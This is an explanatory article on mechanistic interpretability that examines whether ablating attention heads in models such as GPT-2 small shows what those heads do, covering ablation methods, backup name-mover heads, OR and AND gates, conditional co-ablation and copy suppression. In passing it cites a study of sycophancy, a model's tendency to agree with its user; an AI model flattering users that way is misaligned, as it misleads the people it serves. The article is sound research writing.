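# Whether ablating attention heads gives reliable evidence of what those heads do

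## What it means to ablate an attention head

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3 are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in their vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. Attention heads are the parts that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, want to know what individual heads do. One of their standard experiments is ablation, in which they run the model on a text, replace one head's output with something that carries no information about that text, and measure what the model then gets wrong.

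Ablating a head to learn what it does is similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, where researchers infer what damaged tissue did from the deficit that follows. How much an ablation shows about a head depends on how that head connects to the rest of the model.

### From a head's input to token scores

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each vector starts as an encoding of its token, and every layer reads from the vectors and adds its results to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately.

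At every position a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one. A function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using the weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. With x for the stream, A for the attention weights, and V and O marking the value and output matrices, the output at position i is

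hᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

Queries and keys settle which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices settle what it carries over from them.

All heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the heads' averages are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix, because each head has its own block of that matrix. An experimenter can therefore remove one head without changing the others in the same layer. This also works in models where several heads share keys and values (grouped-query attention), because each head still has its own block of the output matrix, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains. The code has to intercept the head before the sum, since afterwards no slice of the layer's output belongs to one head. *When Do Attention-Head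 Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an intervention at the wrong point ablates the wrong quantity.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a final softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Experiments on heads often track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus a competing token's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) established a standard task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the correct token is "Mary" and the competitor is "John". The mean logit difference across 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

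The logit difference suits ablation because it is nearly linear in the residual stream, so each component's contribution adds to it. Probabilities are less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can change because the wrong token's logit changed, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

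### What an attention pattern leaves open

An attention pattern can be read without intervening on the model, but it shows only which positions a head attends to. That isn't enough to infer the head's function. A head that attends from "to" back to "Mary" might pass on the name, or only the fact that a name appeared there, and perhaps no later component uses that information.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) centre their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, on this point. They argue that attention patterns are a source of hypotheses, and that researchers need to intervene on a head to establish that it drives a behaviour. Without an intervention, the evidence may be confounded. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of an internal signal that predicts whether a model will refuse a request.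 An earlier layer might produce both the signal and the refusal, in which case the signal would predict refusals without causing them. Researchers can test whether the signal causes refusals by overwriting it.

Ablation can also reveal heads that inspection misses. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), reports a head in layer 30 that its attention metrics missed. When measured by ablation, this head was the most sycophancy-specific in the dataset.

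Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that the experimenter knows the causal graph with certainty, down to each parameter, can intervene as often as they like, and can read every variable at once. Hardly anyone who studies causes in medicine or economics has these advantages. So there is rarely much doubt that a correctly coded ablation caused the change that followed it, but it is harder to know what to conclude from that change.

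### Three ways to replace the output

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random. In all three methods, the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, so it gives the model no information about that input (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*).

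Zero, mean and resample ablation differ in what they remove from a head's output and what they insert. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into its average and its deviation from the average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation also keeps the average, but replaces the deviation with one from another input.

In an invented example, the correct token is "Mary", the competitor is "John", and the head affects the logit difference only by pushing it towards "Mary". The push is 4 on the prompt under study and 2, 5 and 1 on three other prompts, so the average over all four is 3. The rest of the model contributes 1 to the logit difference, and no later head or MLP uses this head's output.

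| Head's output | Push from the head | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 5 | none |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, drawing the prompt with 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Resample ablation, drawing the prompt with 5 | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Every row shows the same head on the same prompt. Three of the head's four units are its average push, whatever the text, and zero ablation includes them in the loss. Mean ablation includes only the one unit that depends on this prompt. The resample result varies with the draw and can even improve the answer, so researchers average over many draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variance between them. Averaged over all four prompts, resampling here gives −1, the same as mean ablation, but only because everything in the example adds up linearly. When a later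 component responds non-linearly to the head, its average response to many values generally differs from its response to the average value, so the two methods give different results. The choice of replacement can also change the result on real heads.

The constant part of a head's output can be large. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats a warning from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Its output carries no information about the input, yet zeroing it could ruin the model's performance, because later layers may depend on the 100. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation for this reason and found zero ablation noisy in practice.

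The mean depends on the dataset it is taken over. In Wang and colleagues' task sentences, one name always occurs twice, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved that fact. They instead averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing by hand the input that supplies the replacement outputs. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", outputs from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark and little else, while outputs from an Italian version change the language. This lets the experimenter choose which information to test, but a replacement matched this closely to the prompt is no longer independent of it.

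Researchers also choose which positions in the text to ablate. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* suppresses a head at every position, because the head's output at an early position can affect the answer through a later layer.

### Direct effect and total effect

In a real model, later components use a head's output, so McGrath and colleagues distinguish between total and direct effects. The total effect is the change in the model's output when the experimenter replaces the head's output and lets everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter makes the same replacement but holds every other component at its value from the intact run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The experimenter can calculate the direct effect without running the second experiment. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying the head's output by the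 unembedding matrix, with the normalisation scale held fixed, gives the head's direct contribution to each logit.

The total and direct effects of ablating the invented head differ if a later MLP responds to the head's output. If the MLP adds half of whatever the head wrote, the intact logit difference is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. Zero ablation lowers it to 1, so the total effect is −6, while the direct effect is −4. If the MLP instead subtracts half of what the head wrote, the intact logit difference is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and the ablated value is still 1, so the total effect is only −2, while the direct effect is still −4.

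Many heads have almost no direct effect because they prepare information for other heads. A head acting at a position before the one where the answer appears can have no direct effect on the answer, since only attention carries information between positions. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Layer normalisation can contribute to this, because removing the head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions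 grow.

Some experiments hold only part of the later computation fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a variant that records every attention pattern in an intact run and reuses these patterns after removing the head. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the information at those positions has changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim of necessity must always state what stays fixed, and "the effect of the head" is indeed ambiguous without that.

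Both effects also depend on the state of the other heads when they are measured. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's contribution would stay the same if an earlier head changed. Replacing one head at a time generally cannot answer this. Their test compares the later head's effect with the earlier head intact and with it altered. For a pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small's name task, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring for this pair, but they call the result exploratory, and their comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

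### Four claims and what each assumes

Researchers use ablations to support claims of very different strength, and the assumptions behind those claims vary too. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. Lin and Liu audited ten papers for *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They picked the ten by hand, so the result is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

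The most modest claim is that the head matters for a given metric on a given set of prompts. A large drop in that metric after ablation nearly establishes this, but one must still assume that the drop comes from losing the head's information and not from the value that replaces its output. Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. In spoofing, the new value may lead the model to treat the input as a different input, or put the model into a state that no training text produced. This can ruin an answer even if the head had little to do with it. *Thinking Sparks!*, which zeroes heads in reasoning models, therefore takes a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal".

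Concluding that a head does not matter requires further assumptions. One is that nothing else in the model can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an OR gate, in which either of two components suffices for the behaviour. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, although ablating both would destroy it. The prompts must also require what the head does, and the metric must be able to register a loss. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* observes that accuracy cannot fall below its floor and is coarse near its ceiling. Even a continuous measure requires judgement about how large a change matters. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, mean-ablating the first-layer heads of a model trained to continue number sequences raised the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper treats this as practically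 no change, which is fair in absolute terms, although the error doubled.

Ablation is weakest as evidence that a head computes a particular function, such as copying a name. It removes everything the head writes, so the damage does not show which part of the output the model needed. Researchers can infer the function from the damage only by assuming that the task uses nothing else in the output. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes further tests. Researchers can check whether a simple classifier recovers the relevant information from the head, or restore the head's output only at selected positions to find out when the model needs it. The most demanding test moves the head's output from a prompt that requires one operation into a matched prompt that requires another, and checks whether the answer shifts towards the first operation. As the title indicates,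 a head can pass the other tests and fail this one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the general standard, causal abstraction, under which "this head implements copying" is correct if intervening on the description and intervening on the network have the same effects. Zeroing a head does not test whether giving it "Alice" in place of "Mary" pushes the answer towards "Alice", as it should if the head copies names.

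Showing that a head serves only one task requires measuring how ablating it affects some other tasks, using metrics about as sensitive as the one for the original task, and comparing the results with those from ablating other heads. The size of the damage on the original task doesn't show whether the head is specific to that task. In layer 22 of the model in *Gotta Catch them all*, the head whose zeroing changed the output most had a specificity ratio for sycophancy of only about 0.3, while two other heads in the same layer had ratios of 8 to 12.

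## Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and the heads that replace them

The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The subject (John) appears twice, the indirect object (Mary) appears once, and the model should finish with the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other in 99.3% of them and gave it an average probability of 49%. A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that has occurred twice, and outputting the one that remains.

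Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small are the standard example of ablation understating what a head does. Three of these heads push the model towards the correct name, but removing all three hardly changes the answer because other heads compensate.

### The circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out a task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups. Heads have names such as L9H6, which means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

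The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, also detect the repetition, with help from previous-token heads. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and read this information. Their output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers those heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

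Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held the outputs of all other heads fixed. This nearly isolates the head's direct effect, though the MLPs' outputs could still change. Patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching L10H7 and L11H10 raised it, so these two "negative name movers" normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

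The evidence that the three name movers copy names comes from other tests. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more its output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also passed the residual stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only there. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

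Ablating the S-inhibition heads would show only that they are necessary for the task, so Wang and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in particular facts. When the new outputs indicated the wrong position for the first "John" but the right repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the model gave "John" a higher logit than the correct name. With the right position and a random name, it fell only to 2.45. With both position and name reversed, it fell to −3.16. The heads therefore pass on both position and name, and position has the larger effect.

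### How the backup heads came to light

Most groups in the circuit contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had identified all at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching in the model without its name movers. Some heads that had previously made a slight positive contribution were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had also weakened, and L10H7 now pushed towards the correct name. Of the heads that now helped, eight belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a threshold the researchers describe as arbitrary. They called these eight the backup name movers.

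The eight backup name movers don't all behave alike. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 resemble ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while L11H2 favors "John", the wrong answer. L9H7 attends to the second "John", but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether it copies that name or writes against it. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes how a head responds to an ablation and doesn't imply that all eight compute the same thing.

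Wang and colleagues suggest that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. They doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a narrow task. Most of the name movers and backups also help predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model may need a head for other text even if it can predict names without it.

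The usual test of a circuit, called faithfulness, can fail to detect that backup heads are missing. It ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the rest still performs the task. The 26 heads retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a smaller circuit without any backup or negative heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when heads were removed at random or one group at a time. However, a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even with its backups included, the circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter under some ablations.

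### A second set of measurements

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads using zero ablation and a single sentence template, with 96 prompts in each of four random samples. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, or about 11%. The 11% and the earlier 5% come from different prompts and replacement values, so we can infer little about the heads from the gap between them.

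Gong and colleagues also ablated the heads one at a time and compared the sum of the separate losses with the loss from ablating them together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads causes 1.9 times the loss expected from the separate ablations. The excess comes from removing the name movers and the backups together, since removing either group alone causes no more loss than the sum for its individual heads. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 with the name movers in place and 1.02 without them.

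Ablating heads one at a time barely distinguishes name movers from backups. Removing a name mover lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on average, and removing a backup lowers it by about 0.05. Their direct contributions to the logit difference differ much more, at about 0.84 for each name mover and 0.07 for each backup. Name movers stand out in the intact model because of what they write directly to the output, so a researcher who measured only the total effect of ablating each head could easily have overlooked them.

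The eight backups account for only about half of the compensation in Gong and colleagues' figures, although Gong and colleagues credit these heads with keeping the loss small. After the name movers are removed, the backups' combined direct contribution rises by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. These 133 include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already seen weaken. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit were opposing the name movers all along. Removing all eleven name movers and backups still leaves about half of the logit difference, so these heads are not the whole mechanism.

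Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been limiting the drop. This is better evidence of compensation than the rise in the backups' contribution alone, because it measures the effect of preventing that rise.

### Two heads and an OR gate

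Two heads are enough to show the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer toy transformer in which heads A and B each write a fixed number and a later function combines them. Three choices of that function give an OR gate, an AND gate and an "ADDER" gate. Each head writes 1 in the OR and AND versions. In the ADDER version, A writes 1 and B writes 1.5.

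| Gate | Function of the sum x | Both heads intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the heads of the OR gate has an effect only when both are ablated together, so an experimenter who tested them one by one would conclude that neither matters. In the AND gate, ablating either head removes the whole output, so adding up the separate losses would count the same output twice. Separate ablations predict the joint result only in the ADDER gate.

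Philosophers have long discussed this problem. In the counterfactual theory of causation, associated with David Lewis, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablating a single head applies this test to a model. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted the theory along with its known difficulties.

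Overdetermination is one difficulty for the counterfactual test. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. If either rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. The toy OR gate has the same structure, because both heads always write 1 and the function that reads them gives the same output whether one head or both write 1.

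In the slightly different case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, so Billy's rock does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption, and Gong and colleagues' measurements support him. The backups contribute roughly three times as much when the name movers are removed as they do in the intact model, an increase that heads in a plain OR gate would not show.

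According to Mueller, simple ablation finds the preempting cause, here the name movers, and misses only the backup heads. That holds when the backups compensate only partly. If they replaced everything the name movers write, ablating the name movers would not change the output either. The experimenter would then need to measure the heads' direct effects on the output, or ablate the name movers and backups together, to find any of these heads.

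Mueller also warns that causal dependence does not always carry along a chain. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The name task is similar. Ablating the name movers increases the backup heads' output, and the answer then depends on that increase, but the answer is nearly the same with or without the ablation. Ablation can therefore cause two large changes inside the model while barely changing its output.

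For the same reason, ablating a component can change an intermediate step without changing the output. Earlier researchers had extracted a circuit from Pythia-70M, a small language model, by keeping only components whose ablation changed the final answer. In that circuit, a component that recognises number sequences appeared to have no inputs. When Mueller measured what changed that component's activity, he found earlier components that detect particular numbers and others that detect lists of numbers. Later components may therefore use a head even if ablating it leaves the answer unchanged.

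### Gates in the real model

In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them still changes the output. Chen and colleagues later looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small, using both ablation and the reverse operation, restoring components.

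Ablation removes information from a normal run. The reverse procedure, often called denoising, starts from a run on an altered sentence and restores one component's original output. In the OR gate, restoring either head to a run where both are missing brings back the full output, so denoising finds both. In the AND gate, restoring one head has no effect, so denoising misses both. Ablation does the opposite, finding AND gates and missing OR gates, and both procedures find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues ran both procedures on the connections between components and classified each connection by which procedure detected it.

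In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads of the same kind. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head and seem to be interchangeable. AND gates joined different kinds, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and the three name movers reach the output through one of these gates. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' figures, in which the losses from ablating each name mover separately add up to almost exactly the loss from ablating them together.

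The classification is less secure than the toy gates because it depends on how many connections each procedure keeps. Chen and colleagues show that a mismatch puts ADDER connections in the wrong class, so they made both procedures keep equal numbers, which is an assumption about the model. They also report that removing one OR connection has little effect and removing two has more. The first finding is close to the criterion they used to pick the OR connections, so only the second adds much evidence.

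Their toy model also explains why two searches for the same circuit can give different results. Some search methods test components one at a time and remove each one that seems unnecessary. When two heads form an OR gate, such a search removes the first head it tests, because the other is enough to produce the output, and then keeps the second, because the output now depends on it. The order of testing therefore determines which head ends up in the circuit.

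Real heads need not fit one gate exactly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the three types with a continuous quantity, the interaction between a head and the rest of the model, defined as the head's ablation effect minus its denoising effect. In the toy OR gate, each head has an ablation effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. It is +1 in the AND gate and 0 in the ADDER gate.

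In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 has a negative interaction and the S-inhibition head L8H6 a positive one. The backup heads get low scores from ablation because their interaction is negative. Denoising does not solve this, since it gives scores near zero to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which matter only when other heads are active. The choice between the two procedures affects the whole ranking of heads. The rankings correlated at 0.92 when the altered sentence swapped the two names, but at 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

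Because of these interactions, a larger ablation can also do less damage than a smaller one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they replaced only the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Testing every combination of heads would find all the backups, but even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has too many combinations to test. Gong and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation, for researchers who already know some of the heads involved. The test, conditional co-ablation, treats these known heads as the "primary set" and measures whether ablating each other head does more damage when the primary set is also ablated than when the set is intact.

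For each candidate head u and primary set S, the experimenter runs the model in four conditions:

1. intact, which gives the logits z₀;
2. with only u ablated, which gives z_u;
3. with S ablated, which gives z_S;
4. with both S and u ablated, which gives z_Su.

The score compares the effect of losing u in the two situations:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E measures the size of a change across all 50,257 logits. It is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change the model's probabilities and counts as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

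A head scores zero if ablating it does the same damage with or without S, even if that damage is large. A head that never matters also scores zero. A backup scores above zero because ablating it does more damage when S is also ablated. All candidates share the intact run and the run without S, so testing 141 candidates takes 283 evaluations beyond the intact run. The method doesn't need to search through combinations of heads.

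Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find without such a comparison. Their proof uses an invented model in which q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, b is the output of a backup head, and w is the push towards the right answer:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

A third head, n, has the same output as b but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the term containing b is multiplied by zero, so ablating b changes nothing. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of a small change to b, which is also zero. The same is true of n, so any score built from a head's output, gradient and single-ablation effect must give b and n the same value. Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket contains only b. Ablating b then removes all of w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

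The proof covers only those three kinds of information, and other kinds can identify the backups in GPT-2 small without any ablation. The backups' average attention to the correct name is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups very well, but a researcher has to know what a name mover attends to before thinking of that test.

A second result connects the score to the interactions between heads. For two heads u and s, the pairwise interaction is the effect of ablating both, minus the two separate effects. In the toy OR gate this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Larger groups have interactions of their own, defined as whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained. With three name movers, a candidate takes part in seven of them: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Gong and colleagues show that

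(z_S − z_Su) − (z₀ − z_u) = the sum of all interactions between u and members of S

The experimenter can calculate the total on the left side from the four runs alone, without measuring the seven terms. But the total does not show which name movers a backup stands in for, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

### How well it recovers the backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers as the primary set and checked whether it ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random ordering gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

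Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard score from the intact model was 0.665, from the gradient-based method AtP* GradDrop, and ordinary single-head ablation reached 0.603. Measuring each head only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because heads that were already important before the removal also rank highly. Most of the gain comes from subtracting each head's score before the removal from its score afterwards, whichever score is used. The same subtraction applied to AtP* GradDrop gave 0.938.

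A high value can still leave many errors at the top of the list when only eight of 141 heads are backups. The method's first eight choices included four of them, and its first 20 included about six. Some of the other choices may be real compensators that Wang and colleagues' 2% threshold excluded, but this can't be determined from the labels.

The labels are also a problem because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by looking at what changed after they removed the name movers, which favours any method that makes the same comparison. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little directly, and three of them were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single-head ablation scored 0.444, so the advantage of conditional co-ablation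 over single-head ablation does not depend on how the first list was chosen. But a simple check of which heads tend to be active together with the name movers, without any ablation, scored 0.955.

The result for the backups depends on which heads are missing, and general disruption does not explain it. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the model. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, recovery fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than random ordering. Layer normalisation does not explain the result either, since recovery rose to 0.983 when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its values from the intact model.

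Gong and colleagues also tested whether the method's top eight heads play the same part as the known backups. Adding them to a circuit that lacked backups cut its error on the completeness test from 0.47 to 0.24. Removing them together with the name movers gave less convincing results. The logit difference was on average 0.99 away from its value when the known backups were removed instead, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads. They call the match close, but 0.99 is large next to the total loss of 1.30 from removing the name movers and the known backups. For the output probabilities as a whole, removing the top eight heads matched removing the known backups better than removing random heads did.

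### Other tasks and other models

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues had to measure compensation directly. They ablated a primary set, fixed one other head's output at its value in the intact model, and recorded how much further performance fell. They tested four kinds of primary set with three types of prompt each. The method's scores correlated positively with measured compensation in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. This is evidence of a real relationship, but one far too weak to identify individual backup heads.

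They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used the method to choose ten more heads, and removed all 14. In every model, removing these 14 heads did more total damage than removing the same four induction heads with ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

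Random heads are a weak baseline, though. AtP* GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average, with a ratio of 6.9 against 6.7. Ordinary single-head ablation also chose more damaging heads in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. These experiments show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter to the task after the induction heads are gone, but not that those heads were dormant before. The success of the intact-model scores suggests that many were already active.

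The method also requires the analyst to supply the primary set. Including wrong heads harms recovery of the backups more than leaving out correct ones. Recovery was still 0.94 with a single name mover, but it fell to 0.74 when four unrelated heads were added to the three name movers. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had already found the name movers by their direct effect on the output. For an unfamiliar behaviour, a researcher has to find the primary heads first, and single-head ablation is most likely to miss them when their backups work well.

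## Head L10H7: removing everything except the proposed function

Patching L10H7, one of GPT-2 small's two "negative name movers", strengthens the model's preference for the correct name on the name task. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the patching for every head, and L10H7 and L11H10 again gave the two largest increases. On ordinary text, the model's predictions get worse on average without L10H7, although the name-task result alone suggests that the head is useless or even harmful.

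Wang and colleagues had noticed that the negative heads write against names in general. When they reversed the sign of such a head's value and output matrices and passed names through them, the input name was among the top five output tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty for being confident and wrong.

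### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains both the harm on the name task and the benefit on ordinary text with one mechanism. Earlier layers often predict that a word from the text will appear again. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", L10H7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, and the model can answer "war". Without L10H7, the model predicts "love" again, according to a companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*.

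In the name task, the model is about to copy "Mary", which is the right answer. Copying is correct in every sentence of the task, so suppressing the copy can only hurt. A different suppressing head can help on the same task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a head in the fully trained Pythia 160M that gives 0.93 of its attention to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", the wrong answer. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the logit difference by 2.66.

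McDougall and colleagues measured how L10H7 affects the model's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The 5% of predictions on which the head helped most accounted for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions: a token from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions before L10H7, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

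Those are the predictions on which the head is most useful. Over all predictions, L10H7 does harm almost as often as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers also directly harm more than a quarter of predictions, and L9H5 harms the majority, although its average effect is beneficial. If ablating a head improves the answer on one task, that is therefore weak evidence that the model would be better off without the head.

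The hedging idea also has some support. Removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from being overconfident on balance to being underconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a by-product rather than the reason the head formed during training.

L11H10 also performs copy suppression, though to a lesser extent. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads with the clearest signs of copy suppression are among the three that push hardest against the right answer on the name task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when models list several answers to one question, attention in later layers similarly lowers the logits of answers already given.

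### Evidence from the weights

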